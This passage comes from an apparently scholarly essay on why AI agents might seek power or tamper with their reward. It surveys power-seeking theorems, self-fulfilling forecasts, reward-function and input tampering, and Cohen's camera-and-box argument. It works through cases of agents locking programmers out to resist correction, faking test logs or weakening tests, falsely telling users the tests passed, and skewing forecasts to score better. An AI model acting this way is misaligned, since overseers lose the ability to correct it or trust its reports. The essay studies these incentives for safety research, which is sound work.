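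But when decisions come in sequence, Gallow finds that Sia is biased towards options that leave her more choices later. In one example, Sia is offered a different prize each day and can take it and end the game, or wait. With ten prizes, the first is her favourite only one time in ten, so she waits nine times in ten.

The neutral result for transcripts therefore relies on the agent having as many later choices without control as with it. The display example meets this condition because the agent keeps typing after the handover. If the rater instead ended the session on taking over the display, there would be only one transcript after a handover and still four after keeping control. Even among preferences over full transcripts, the share favouring control would then rise from 1/2 to 4/5. Turner's dead agent still makes choices that have no effect on the image, whereas a real shutdown would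 end the choices too.

Gallow proves a second bias, assuming that Sia's desires follow a bell curve. When she has three or more options, she is somewhat more likely to choose one that leaves less to chance. This bias matters for ratings because human raters are unpredictable, whereas the result for action-observation histories assumes that each action has a fixed effect.

A version of the display example with only one step after the handover decision shows the effect of chance. An agent with control can choose between two transcripts. An agent without control can still type *a* or *b*, but the rater then shows 0 or 1 with equal probability, so each choice is a coin flip between two transcripts. If all six utilities are independent random numbers between 0 and 1, keeping control is better about 59% of the time, because averaging two random numbers makes very high values rarer. If instead one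 transcript is worth 1 and the other five are worth 0, with each equally likely to be the favourite, handing over is better two-thirds of the time, because four of the six transcripts are reachable only by handing over. So when the rater is unpredictable, counting transcripts is no longer enough to determine which option is more often better, and the result depends on what kind of random utility we assume.

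The third bias is towards keeping one's present desires. In Gallow's example, Sia can either keep her desires and then choose between *a* and *b*, or accept new desires that will make her choose *a*. She can reach two of the three possible worlds by keeping her desires, so if how much she likes each world is independent of the others and follows the same distribution, she keeps them two times in three. Gallow considers this the most plausible item on the usual list of convergent goals. This bias would apply to an agent facing another round of training, if the agent cared about what happened afterwards.

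Gallow doesn't conclude from this that such an agent would be a catastrophe by default. A bias towards having more choices can lead an agent to risk its own survival. Suppose Sia can either take a safe option that ends the game or play a round of Russian roulette, which has a one-in-six chance of killing her and otherwise gives her the same decision again. Roulette has more choices after it, so Sia is more likely to play if her desires are random. Gallow also points out that the more likely of two outcomes can still be very unlikely. People asked for a number between one and a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they probably won't say either.

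### From a share to a prediction

In two papers, Thorstad has criticised the use of these theorems as evidence of danger. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) separates three claims: that power would help with many goals, that many agents will pursue it, and that they will pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Money, for example, would help Thorstad with many things, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. The argument for catastrophe depends on the third claim, while Turner's theorems are mainly about keeping options open and avoiding shutdown. The display example has the same limitation. It can show that an agent would hold on to two digits, but not what else the agent would do to keep them.

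Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, also objects to the relabelling. An agent acts on its own values, not on rearrangements of them, so we can't directly predict what it will do by counting the rearrangements. The count would be relevant if training could easily have produced the rearranged values instead, but showing this would take a separate argument. Thorstad gives the example of someone who could help an old lady, mug her, insult her or murder her. Most rearrangements of the correct moral values would favour one of the other actions over helping, but this gives us no reason to expect a reasonably decent person to attack her. Turner now criticises his own result about histories. He still considers the technical claims correct but calls them "practically irrelevant to alignment", because reward functions are not goals and real agents do not choose optimally.

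In another of Thorstad's objections, designers replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can move around in but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most relabelled agents will go there voluntarily. We can do the same to the display by giving the agent a toy screen after the handover, with three possible pictures at each of the two remaining steps. There are then nine histories with the handover and four without it, so 9/13 of the relabelled preferences over what the agent sees favour giving up the ratings. If this would work, designers have an easy fix. But an agent that wants high ratings has no use for a toy screen, so it seems that it would regard all the pictures as equally pointless. In that case, counting outcomes is a poor guide to what agents want.

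The best reply is Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), which uses a random utility function to represent our ignorance of an agent's goals. Tarsney assumes that the distribution of utility functions favours no outcome over another, rules out no region of possible utilities, and gives zero probability to the agent being indifferent to everything. An agent's power is the range of lotteries, or probability distributions over outcomes, that it can bring about. If one option makes available every lottery that another does and some more, an agent with a random utility function is strictly more likely to choose it than the other. If the smaller set of lotteries also lies in the interior of the larger, so that from any lottery in the smaller set the agent could shift a little probability towards any outcome and stay within the larger set, the agent will choose the larger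 set with probability 1.

Neither result uses relabelling, so Dreamland is not a counterexample. Its states are new outcomes that an agent can't reach if it stays out of Dreamland. The results also apply fairly well to an agent that cares only about its ratings. Without the coloured light, the agent cares only which two digits appear. If the rater would show 0 and 0, an agent with control can show that pattern or any of the other three. With random utilities, three-quarters of such agents strictly prefer to keep control and the rest have no preference. If the rater is unpredictable and might show any of the four patterns, every agent that prefers some patterns to others does better with control, because it can choose its favourite instead of getting a random one. This holds for the agent that simply wants more 1s, without assuming that its preference is random.

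Gallow could answer that an agent may care who set the digits. A 0 from the rater is then a different outcome from a 0 the agent typed, and neither option contains the other. This would be true of an agent that wanted to earn its ratings. But an agent that cares *only* about the digits can't make that distinction, so Tarsney's description of the outcomes is the right one for this agent.

Tarsney concedes that real options are rarely so neatly nested, because most choices close off some possibilities as they open others. For example, an agent that seized the rating display might lose its access to the calendar library. If it cared about both, we couldn't say whether seizing the display gave it more power without knowing something about its goals. Tarsney expects the theorems to be more useful for predicting agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, since they would have to give up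 very little for it.

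## Preferences about text

An agent that cares only about text may still have reasons to influence the world, and these differ a great deal depending on which text it cares about. The text could be the words the agent is about to write, the replies it gets, a log that someone may edit next month, or a forecast that changes events once people read it.

### The agent's own next words

If the calendar agent wants only to describe the patch plainly in its next sentence, it has an act preference, like wanting to write a correct patch now. Once it has written the sentence, it has nothing left to protect or take control of.

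An agent that cares only about the wording of its text can still do harm, because the text can also be a command, such as one that deletes files. The agent would be indifferent to whether the files were deleted.

The preference also becomes less modest if it covers more than the next few words. A poet who wants a rhyming couplet won't end the first line with "month", because almost nothing rhymes with it. An agent that cares about a whole page of its own text can also choose early words that make the later ones easier. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, a study of how people might safely use language models as predictors, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) mostly set this possibility aside by assuming a *myopic* predictor, which makes each output the best prediction it can and never picks early outputs for the sake of later ones. They leave open whether training would produce such a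 model.

### Replies from people and tools

A transcript also contains what users and tools send back. Suppose the agent wants the user to reply "Thanks, that works". It could repair the library, but it could also confidently tell the user that the tests passed, or talk the user out of trying a date in February. Unless it can edit the log, it can only get the reply through the user, so it has a reason to influence what the user thinks. In experiments, some trained models have manipulated users in this way.

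*Agent Incentives* (2021) gives a formal test for reasons of this kind. We draw an arrow from each thing to whatever it directly influences, including the agent's decision and its utility. The agent can have what the paper calls an instrumental control incentive over some item only if a path of arrows runs from the decision, through that item, to the utility. For the two preferences so far, the paths are:

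decision → wording → utility

decision → wording → user's opinion → user's reply → utility

An agent with the first preference may still change the user's opinion, but only as a side effect, because no arrow leads from the opinion to the utility. With the second preference, the opinion lies on the path from the agent's action to the utility. One of the paper's examples is a recommendation system that could show polarising content to make users' clicks more predictable.

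The diagram shows where such an incentive is possible but not how strong it is. If the user tests the code on every date in the calendar before saying thanks, the agent's best way to influence the user's opinion is to fix the bug. Similarly, an agent that wants the words "all tests passed" to appear in a tool's output has a reason to weaken the tests, unless it cannot change them.

### The stored copy

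When the session ends, the transcript becomes a file, and a preference about the file can last as long as the file does. Byrnes's exchange about the author's logbook showed that the agent's reason to forge entries depends on how secure the record is. But if people choose plans by what the record will show, they can end up with a forged record even when no agent wants one.

Hubinger and colleagues discuss a thought experiment in which a model predicts what a security camera in a vault will film. If a thief takes the diamond and puts up a screen showing the diamond in its place, the camera films the same picture as if nothing had happened. Even if the model predicts the picture perfectly, its users won't know whether they still have the diamond. Now suppose the users ask it to forecast the footage for a thousand security plans and carry out the plan with the best predicted footage. They could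 easily pick one that involves a screen. The predictor doesn't prefer that plan, but the users' method of choosing favors it, just as an agent's preference about the footage would.

### When a prediction changes the outcome

The sociologist Robert Merton coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1948 for a false belief that leads people to act in ways that make it true. His illustration, as *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009) recounts, was a run on a bank. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, turned the bank run into a numerical example. A newspaper's AI publishes the probability p that customers will rush to withdraw their money. Readers react, and the actual probability becomes

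f(p) = p − 1.5 × (p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

A fixed point is a prediction that is still accurate after people have read it, so that f(p) = p. Here there are three, at 10%, 60% and 90%. If the newspaper publishes 30%, the true figure falls to about 25%, so 30% is not a fixed point.

To score the AI, we can use the logarithm of the probability it gave to whatever then happened. The score is never above zero, and closer to zero is better. When predictions can't affect outcomes, a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting what it really believes. The same score with its sign reversed is the loss that developers use to train language models to predict text. In the bank example it gives these results:

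| Published chance of a run | Actual chance | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5% | 8.6% | −0.301 |
| 10% | 10% | −0.325 |
| 30% | 24.6% | −0.565 |
| 60% | 60% | −0.673 |
| 90% | 90% | −0.325 |
| 97% | 93.6% | −0.252 |

If the AI cared only about its score and could publish only fixed points, it would be indifferent between a fairly safe bank and one that will probably collapse. If it could publish any forecast, it would score best with one of about 97%. That forecast is slightly dishonest and very likely to cause a run, and it scores well because nearly certain events are easy to predict.

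The dishonesty also arises beyond this example. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that every scoring rule that normally rewards honesty fails to do so in some situation where a prediction can influence the outcome, even if there is only one fixed point. For two outcomes, they found rules that keep the error arbitrarily small. But these rules make accuracy exponentially more valuable at some probabilities than at others, so they would be hard to use in practice. For three or more outcomes, no rule can keep the error arbitrarily small in general.

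Hubinger and colleagues worry more about which outcome such a predictor would choose. They argue that very predictable worlds are often bad, since "live humans are harder to predict than dead ones". People would presumably refuse to act on a forecast that led to an obvious catastrophe, but the predictor would then have a reason to look for futures that are predictable and only *look* good. Even a forecast that everyone dislikes can come true. For example, if an AI predicts that a share price will fall, each shareholder is better off selling, although they would all prefer the price to rise.

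A predictor has a strong reason to influence the world if it has a preference for a good score and chooses its predictions by their effect on that score, even though its preference is only about the accuracy of some text. Training on prediction may not produce such a predictor.

### What training gives credit for

We can split the effect of a slightly higher forecast on the expected score into two parts:

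change in score = (change with the chance of a run held fixed) + f′(p) × ln(p / (1 − p))

Here f′(p) is the rate at which the actual chance of a run changes with the forecast. The second part is how much the score changes because the forecast affects the outcome. At the honest forecast of 90%, the first part is zero and the second is 0.64 × ln 9, or about 1.4, so a forecaster seeking a higher score would raise its forecast.

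In ordinary next-word training, the text already exists. The next word of an old newspaper article stays the same whatever the model predicts, so f′(p) is zero and the model gets no credit for steering. It can improve its score only by predicting better. But Hubinger and colleagues point out that fixed data doesn't train the model to ignore its influence either, because it contains no cases where doing so would have made a difference. So the training data doesn't determine how the model will behave when people start acting on its forecasts.

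Suppose the newspaper publishes a forecast every day and trains the AI on what happens. *Stop gradients lead to fixed point predictions* (Treutlein and Hudson) shows that the result depends on how the training software calculates the update. The usual method takes the day's outcome as given and makes it a little more probable in the next forecast. On average this uses only the first part of the formula, so the AI gets no credit for steering the outcome. The forecasts settle at a fixed point instead. In the bank example, the bank's fate depends on where the AI starts. Forecasts that start below 60% drift to 10%, and those that start above 60% drift to 90%.

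Other methods try out different forecasts and reinforce the ones that scored well. These methods also give a forecast credit for any score it gained by steering the outcome, so they would push the forecast past 90% towards 97%. Much of the reinforcement learning that developers use on agents works this way. It rewards an action for raising the score, even if the action did so by changing the people or files that determine the score.

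Even the drift towards fixed points can look like manipulation to an outside observer. Abram Demski's story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* is about a general prediction machine whose makers worry that it will produce self-fulfilling prophecies. In a later discussion, he imagined someone who often asks the machine what they are going to do and tends to do what it predicts. The person's behaviour becomes a little more regular, the machine learns the new pattern, and the behaviour becomes more regular still. Together they reach a fixed point, although the machine never searches for one. The machine also doesn't need to identify itself as the source of the prophecy. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren’t Always About Self-Awareness* considers a predictor that has only a fuzzy model of itself and represents itself from the outside, like any other object.

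A language model's predictions affect what it predicts most directly when it reads its own output. If it picks each next word at random according to its own prediction p, the word's actual distribution is also p, so f(p) = p for every p and every prediction is accurate. The model scores best on text with no uncertainty, such as one word repeated forever. Training it on its own samples in the usual way does not, on average, push it toward such text, but a method that rewarded the total score would. Hubinger and colleagues similarly argue that when people feed a model's answers back to it as the next question, a more agent-like model might choose early answers that make the later ones easier to predict.

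### Learners that change their own data

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested whether small learning systems would change their own future data when doing so improved their performance. They call an incentive "hidden" if the learner behaves as though it weren't there. Their two main tests are so simple that any learner sensitive to the incentive should act on it.

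In one test, the learner predicts two random numbers at each step. Both average zero, so the best prediction for each is zero. But if the second prediction is above 0.5, the first number will be exactly zero at the next step. Predicting above 0.5 adds at least 0.25 to the expected squared error now and removes the variance of the first number from the error at the next step, so it reduces error in the long run if that variance is greater than 0.25.

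In the other test, the learner plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting earns the learner half a point more than cooperating in the current round but lowers its reward in the next round by one point. A learner that always defects gets −0.5 a round, and one that always cooperates gets 0. The researchers set the learning method to count only the current reward, so a learner passes the test if it defects.

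With ordinary training, the learners almost always passed both tests. The researchers then added population-based training as an outer layer. It runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Learners in large populations often failed the tests, even though the reward was the same, and they failed more often when the copying was more frequent.

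This happened even when the software copied learners after every step, which seems to leave no time for a sacrifice of immediate reward to bring more reward later. Krueger and colleagues explain it with an example of five learners that all cooperate. One switches to defecting and gets the highest reward, so the software copies it over a second learner. In the next round, the copy benefits from the second learner's earlier cooperation, while the original loses reward because it defected. The software then copies the second learner, now a defector, back over the first. The cycle repeats, and defection doesn't spread to the other three.

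Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, failed even without an outer layer in 10 of 30 runs, though only from a specially chosen starting point. Because the learner usually repeated its last move, cooperation mostly followed cooperation, and defection mostly followed defection. This made cooperating look better than it was in any single round.

The researchers also simulated a news recommender. Users became more interested in whatever topic the system put at the top, and came back more often if they liked that topic. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also changed the users' interests and the mix of users faster. Above 60% accuracy, it produced more change than ordinary training did at the same accuracy. To try to prevent these changes, the researchers kept moving learners between copies of the environment, so that any reward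 one learner gave up benefited another. This worked well in the two simple tests but not in the recommender.

The researchers designed these toy systems to reward steering, and none of the learners had a preference in the sense of planning for a result. But the experiments show that changing the training method can reward steering without changing the score itself. Treutlein and Hudson expect the same effect from a search over training settings that judges each setting by its total loss over an episode.

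Later research on predictions that affect their own data is mostly called "performative prediction". The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes the field as looking for algorithms whose models do well on the data they bring about. This aim differs from Krueger's, because a recommender that made its users more predictable could count as a success. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026) extends the theory to language models whose deployment shapes their later training data. It is mainly about measuring uncertainty in such a loop, and it targets the stable points where retraining no longer changes the model. In the bank example, 10% and 90% are both stable, so stability alone wouldn't protect the bank.

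### Forecasts that nobody reads

If the trouble comes from people reading the forecast, one remedy is to score only the forecasts that nobody reads. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed this for an oracle, an AI that does nothing except answer questions. Occasionally, at random, a device hides the answer from everyone. An automatic system then waits to see what happens and scores the answer. The rest of the time the oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down, and only then do people read what it wrote. Its reward is

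R = I × S

where S is the accuracy score and I is 1 if the device hid the answer and 0 if it didn't. The oracle can gain nothing from an answer that people read, so it has no reason to manipulate them. It does best by predicting what would happen if nobody saw its answer.

The drawback is that people then read an answer to a slightly different question. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 imaginary companies. When people read a forecast, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the forecast. A company that would have earned 6 therefore earned 7.8 after a published forecast of 6, whereas a published forecast of 10.5 would have been accurate. The network's error fell to zero for hidden forecasts but not for published ones.

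The design also requires an automatic scoring system that cannot be manipulated. If people respond to a hidden answer by asking a second oracle the same question, the first oracle can predict this, and its forecast will again depend on what people read. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant in which the answer is hidden only in the world model the oracle uses for planning, so nobody has to throw away a real answer.

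Hubinger and colleagues see a problem with asking a general predictor to assume that people ignored its forecast. People rarely ignore a powerful predictor, so the predictor might infer that something odd had happened, such as a deceptive AI having already taken over. Other AIs might also guess the forecast and act on it even if no human saw it. The researchers think it would probably be necessary to ask only about worlds without powerful AI.

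### Systems without memory

Some people think a system that keeps no memory avoids these problems. A commenter on Byrnes's *Consequentialism & corrigibility* argued that such a system has no outside world to optimise. People give it component prices, it returns a design, and the interaction ends. The commenter thought this was a basic feature of the software and would hold however clever the system became.

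A system that answers once and keeps no memory could still have a goal about the world. It can't benefit later from what it does now, but it could care about what happens after it answers, just as someone who expects to die tonight can write a will. It could act on that goal by putting instructions in the design it produces for other people to carry out.

Krueger's prisoner's dilemma experiment shows that having no memory doesn't rule out steering either. Each learner was a single number that set how often it defected. It couldn't observe or remember anything, yet many learners ended up sacrificing reward now for reward later. The environment stored the previous move, and the copying process kept the learners that benefited from that stored move.

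Byrnes also objected, more practically, that systems of the commenter's kind wouldn't be powerful enough. He thinks an AI that could do original research would have to set its own intermediate goals and reason about how to reach them. Developers have since moved far in this direction by giving language models tools and memory. The model may keep nothing from one call to the next, but the software around it feeds the transcript back in, so the transcript serves as its memory. *A case for LLMs as self predictors* describes the model's words and their effects through this software as actions that close a loop between the predictor and its environment. The essay defines an action as a kind of belief that becomes more likely to be true because the predictor holds it. For example, an agent that confidently predicts it will submit a patch then submits it.

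The loop can also run across sessions. Suppose the calendar agent saves a note about which explanations the user accepted without checking. The next day, the software gives the note to a new copy of the model, which can use it to get the preferred reply from the user.

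## Preferences about the reward signal

A reward function is the program that turns information about the world into the number in the reward register. An agent that wants a high number can do good work, but it could also rewrite the program or feed it false information. Whether it has a reason to tamper in these ways depends on exactly what it maximises, and a small change to that objective can remove the reason.

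### From the action to the reward

The earlier arrows from an agent's decision to its utility are part of a causal influence diagram. In these diagrams, squares represent decisions, diamonds represent utility and circles represent everything else. Arrows into a decision are dotted and show what the agent knows when it decides.

*The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) uses the example of a lecturer who wants students to do well in a test and must decide whether to put a lecture online. The decision affects attendance, which affects the results, so the lecturer can have a control incentive over attendance, but not over illness, which the decision doesn't affect. More exactly, an agent has a control incentive over an item if, whichever of its best policies it follows, there is a situation in which a different decision would change the agent's expected utility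 by acting only through that item. An older definition ignored whether the agent could influence the item, so under it a chess program always had an incentive over its opponent's immediate resignation.

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, applied these diagrams to reward. They write the reward at time t as

R_t = R(S_t; Θ_t)

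S_t is the state of the world, and Θ_t stands for the reward function's parameters as a computer stores them at that moment, such as how much the function pays for each diamond the agent collects. Two sorts of path then lead from the agent's action to its reward:

action → state of the world → reward

action → stored parameters → reward

An agent can get more reward by changing the state of its environment or by changing the parameters of its reward function. Its users usually benefit only from the first, but the agent gets its reward either way. So it may have a reason to change the parameters, unless the function already gives the maximum reward in every state. Everitt and colleagues call such a change reward function tampering, a form of what people often call wireheading. In one of their examples, a bug in some versions of a Super Mario game lets a player run arbitrary code by making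 the right sequence of moves. A capable agent might use the bug to set its own score.

They also describe a small grid world in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds, but the stored parameters initially give reward for rocks. If the agent walks past the user, the user corrects the parameters. The agent can also step on two special squares to switch the reward for rocks or for diamonds between −1 and +1. An agent that maximises its reward sets both values to +1 and collects rocks as well as diamonds.

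The special squares are physically like any others, and Everitt and colleagues point out that nothing in a standard model of the environment marks them as a reward function. Stepping on them is tampering only because the designers interpret them as a reward function and assumed that the agent would leave them alone. An agent that wants the highest number makes no mistake by its own standard when it steps on them.

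### Judging the future by today's function

Suppose an agent has five steps left, and each step of honest work earns a reward of 1. It can instead spend one step rewriting the reward function so that the register receives 10 at every later step, whatever the agent does. Honest work throughout would earn 5, while tampering at the first step would earn 4 × 10 = 40, so an agent that maximises reward tampers immediately. Waiting until the fourth step would earn only 3 + 10 = 13, and tampering at the fifth would add nothing because no steps would remain.

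Everitt and colleagues trace a remedy for reward tampering to Jürgen Schmidhuber, who in 2007 was designing agents that could change any part of their own code. In this approach, called current-reward-function optimisation, the agent judges every future state by the reward function it has now. At time k, it adds up R(S_t; Θ_k) over the future instead of R(S_t; Θ_t). The current function rewards work, so a row of 10s in the register earns nothing. If tampering ends the work, the agent compares 5 for working with 0 for tampering.

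Whether the agent expects tampering to end the work depends on how it predicts its own later choices. After the rewrite, its later self will judge by the new function, which gives a reward of 10 for anything and so gives no reason to work. An agent that accounts for this expects 0 from tampering. Everitt and colleagues also describe an agent that plans as if it would always use today's function. This agent expects to do four steps of work after the rewrite, which is still worse than five.

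The two designs differ more when people want to change the function. Suppose a programmer will replace it after the second step, and everything the agent does after that will be worthless by the current function. The agent could use its first step to lock the programmer out.

| How the agent plans | Work, with no change to the function | Rewrite the function first | Work, and let the programmer change the function | Lock the programmer out first, then work |
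|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds up whatever reward arrives | 5 | 40 | 2, plus whatever the new function pays | 4 |
| Uses today's function and expects its later self to use the new one | 5 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Uses today's function and plans as if it always will | 5 | 4 | 5 | 4 |

The agent in the second row locks the programmer out, and the one in the third row does not. In the grid world, likewise, an agent of the second kind avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks. An agent of the third kind walks past the user, who corrects its reward function, and the agent then collects diamonds as the designers intended. Everitt and colleagues think the choice between these designs depends on whether it matters more that the agent protects its reward function from accidents or that users can change it.

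Neither of these agents cares about the register. The one that avoids the user does so because it wants rocks in the goal area and expects a corrected successor to stop putting them there, which is an example of instrumental convergence. So designers can stop an agent from caring about its score and still end up with one that has an ordinary goal about the state of the world and the usual reasons to protect that goal.

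The results also assume that the stored parameters affect the world only through the agent's actions. If other agents could read them, for example, the agent might change them to look more cooperative. The reward must also depend only on states of the world, not on which reward function is in place later. If the agent anticipates that its later self will have a different aim, the results also require that the parameters carry no information about how the world works. Otherwise the agent might alter them to learn from the user's reaction. On a real computer, the parameters are part of the physical state of the world. The diagram keeps them separate from S_t, but designers would have to get the agent to respect that separation.

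Other designs let an agent plan for corrections without resisting them. In one, the agent tries to maximise the reward its users *intend* and treats what they tell it as evidence about that reward. Its only reason to influence the evidence is to make it more informative, so in the grid world it goes straight to the user to find out what to collect. Everitt and colleagues note that such an agent might interrogate people by force, or might ignore a correct instruction because it misunderstood how people express their wishes. In another design, the agent uses the reward function that its users *would* have given it if it had followed some fixed, harmless policy, such as standing next to the user.

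In *Stable Pointers to Value II*, Demski calls an agent's incentive to hack whatever system feeds it rewards the "easy problem of wireheading". It is easy because the incentive disappears if the agent judges plans by its current evaluation function. The hard problem is that this function may have to measure how much a person likes the result, which an agent can usually manipulate. The current function would then give a high score to a plan to manipulate the person, so judging plans by it doesn't help.

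### False inputs

An agent can also change the information the reward function receives, without changing the function itself. Everitt and colleagues call this RF-input tampering (RF stands for reward function). In one of their hypothetical examples, a self-driving car uses a bug in its GPS receiver to appear to be at its destination, and stops driving. In another version of the grid world, the agent can add fake diamonds to what it observes. To get the most reward, it covers its whole view with them and then goes to the goal area.

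An agent that judges the future by today's reward function can still fake the evidence the function uses. Suppose the function gives a reward of 1 for each step at which a log shows a passing test, and honest work produces a pass on three steps out of five. The agent could instead spend the first step faking the log so that the other four show a pass. This doesn't change the reward function, so both kinds of agent that use today's function would count 4 for faking and 3 for honest work, and would fake the log.

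The extreme case is the delusion box, which Ring and Orseau proposed in 2011. As *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) explains, it is a function d that the agent can place between itself and the environment, so that it receives

o = d(o_e)

where o_e is the observation that the environment sends. An agent that maximises reward gets a constant 1 with the box and an average below 1 without it. Ring and Orseau argue that agents that seek reward, agents that seek a goal and agents that seek accurate predictions would all use the box, although *Model-based Utility Functions* notes that the arguments are not complete proofs. They also use the agent's estimate of how likely it is that such a box exists. An agent that seeks knowledge would not use the box consistently, presumably because it could learn little from observations it had made up.

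Using the box has a drawback for other agents too. If an agent and its reward function receive the same observations, falsifying them deprives the agent of accurate information that it may need to keep getting reward. Everitt and colleagues point out that this drawback disappears if the two have separate inputs. For a coding agent, the log that goes to a rater can be separate from what the agent reads while it works, so a false log need not mislead the agent.

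One fix is to calculate the reward from the full history of the agent's actions and observations. In the grid world, such a function could reward only the best way of collecting the diamond, which is to go up one square, move right and stay there. This works in principle whenever there is a fixed policy that reliably does the task. But if designers knew that policy, it would usually be easier to program it directly. They want a reward function that detects success and an agent that works out how to achieve it.

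Everitt and colleagues find more promise in the researcher Bill Hibbard's idea of calculating the reward from what the agent *believes* about the world. An agent that has taped pictures of diamonds to its lens can still keep track of where the real diamonds are, because it remembers taping up the pictures and can remove them later. If its reward is calculated from its beliefs, the pictures don't increase that reward.

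The reward function then has to interpret the beliefs correctly. One model might store 90% confidence that the world is in state 1 rather than state 2 as the pair (0.9, 0.1), while a retrained model stores the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). A function written for the first format would reward the opposite behaviour after retraining. An agent that foresaw this might try to preserve its present model of the world, much as the rock-collecting agent tries to preserve its reward function. Designers can again avoid this by having the agent plan as if its model would never change. But the function might still misinterpret some beliefs, and the agent could get reward by coming to hold them. The method also can't help if nothing the agent observes shows whether the task is complete.

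If the fix works, the agent wants real diamonds in the goal area and has no reason to interfere with its reward function or its camera. It may still want a great many diamonds. Everitt and colleagues leave open whether the designers chose a good reward function.

### The number on the box

These fixes assume that designers can choose how the agent evaluates its plans. In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) instead consider an agent that has to learn its goal from the rewards it observes. They argue that this agent "can never disambiguate the message from the referent". If people send a large reward because something in the world pleases them, the agent may conclude that sending the reward is what pleased them, and no observation can refute that.

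In the Hear This Idea episode, Cohen describes two models that an agent might form of its reward when a camera films a box displaying a number for how well the world is going. The distal model predicts that the reward equals the number on the box. The proximal model predicts that it equals the number the camera films. Both models fit all of the data as long as nothing comes between the box and the camera. The agent can tell the models apart by holding a sheet of paper between the two.

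| | Box shows 0.4, nothing in front of the camera | Box shows 0.4, paper in front of the camera shows 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Distal model predicts | 0.4 | 1 does not arrive; the reward is still 0.4 |
| Proximal model predicts | 0.4 | 1 |
| Reward that arrives | 0.4 | 1 |

The experiment refutes the distal model. If the agent then maximises reward according to the proximal model, Cohen thinks its best plan is to take permanent control of everything that could affect the camera. The agent can always slightly raise the chance that the rewards continue by spending more resources on protection, including protection against comets.

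Cohen uses six assumptions to get from this example to a prediction about advanced agents:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about how its environment works, including where reward comes from, at least as well as a person would.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information.
3. It doesn't start out with an overwhelming bias towards the distal model.
4. Experiments are cheap for it.
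5. It has enough possible actions that some course of action would let it take over the world.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a less capable one in any contest that it is possible to win.

The first four assumptions give the agent a reason to interfere with the camera, and the last two concern whether it can succeed. Cohen doubts that the argument works for agents that are only somewhat advanced, because people would switch them off as soon as they did anything that looked bad, so interfering would be a poor way to get reward in the long run.

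A small calculation shows how assumptions three and four work together. Suppose honest work brings 0.5 a step, and the sheet of paper would bring 1 a step if the proximal model is right and nobody interferes. The agent gives the proximal model a probability p, has N steps left and would lose one step's reward by running the test. The test costs 0.5 and brings an expected gain of p × 0.5 × (N − 1), so it is worth running if

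p × (N − 1) > 1

If p is 10%, the agent should run the test when it has more than 11 steps left. If p is one in a billion, it needs more than a billion steps left. Cohen therefore thinks that assumption three fails for a chess program. "I get reward for winning" is a far simpler idea than "I am on a planet with a computer that rewards me when it records a win", so the program would never use a move to test the second idea. Assumption four fails for a *myopic* agent, which cares only about the next few rewards. Cohen has also designed an agent that deliberately violates assumption two, but expects ordinary progress in reinforcement learning to produce agents that satisfy it.

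A podcast host asked whether people could show the agent some sheets of paper during training and tell it that those rewards didn't count. Cohen answered that they would need some way to tell it, such as a button that cancels the reward. The proximal model would then become "what the camera films, unless someone presses the button", which still fits the data. Adding such complications might eventually make the proximal model too complex for the agent to take seriously. Cohen would like people to investigate that possibility.

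Demski found a similar problem in an agent that never tries to predict its reward. In *Stable Pointers to Value II*, people teach a system to build bridges by labelling examples. If the system judges success by its camera, it can succeed by playing itself a video of a bridge. People could label examples with a television in front of the camera as failures, but they can't think of every trick in advance. A better system would first learn a model of the physical world, then learn which situations in it contain a bridge. It would reject the video because no bridge is there. But the hypothesis that "building a bridge" means "being one of the situations that people labelled as building a bridge" fits the examples at least as well as the intended one. More labelled examples can't refute it, because people will have labelled those too. Demski suggests that people could judge the system's hypotheses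 directly, for instance by classifying bridges in imaginary worlds where nobody labels anything. The system would then have to explain its hypotheses in terms that people understand.

The sheet of paper shows the agent what its reward depends on, but learning this changes the agent's aim only if it was already aiming for reward. An agent that cares about the number on the box because it wants the world to go well could run the same experiment and adopt the same proximal model, but it would learn only that paper can change what the camera reads. Cohen intends the first assumption to cover this. In a discussion of the argument, he says the assumption implies that the agent deliberately works out where reward comes from, and he regrets that the wording didn't make this clear. A critic replied there that an agent can do this without wanting reward. So the conclusion depends mostly on the third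 assumption and on the claim that a very capable agent will try to get reward.

In *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, Cohen imagines many careless groups running very advanced agents, and gives only a 10% chance, which he calls optimistic, that at least one of the argument's assumptions fails for every such agent. He then adds up the ways that people might survive, most of which involve governments or others preventing such agents, and gets at most 61%. These are one researcher's guesses, and a reader who doubts that capable agents will aim for reward would think the assumptions much more likely to fail.

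### Does training make an agent want reward?

Turner's 2022 essay argues that training with a reward signal generally does not make a system care about the signal itself. On this account, reward strengthens the thoughts and decisions that led to it. If you eat pizza with friends and enjoy it, your brain may reinforce thoughts such as "the pizza shop is nearby" and "it'll be fun to see my friends". It would reinforce the thought "this will activate my reward circuits" only if you had been thinking that.

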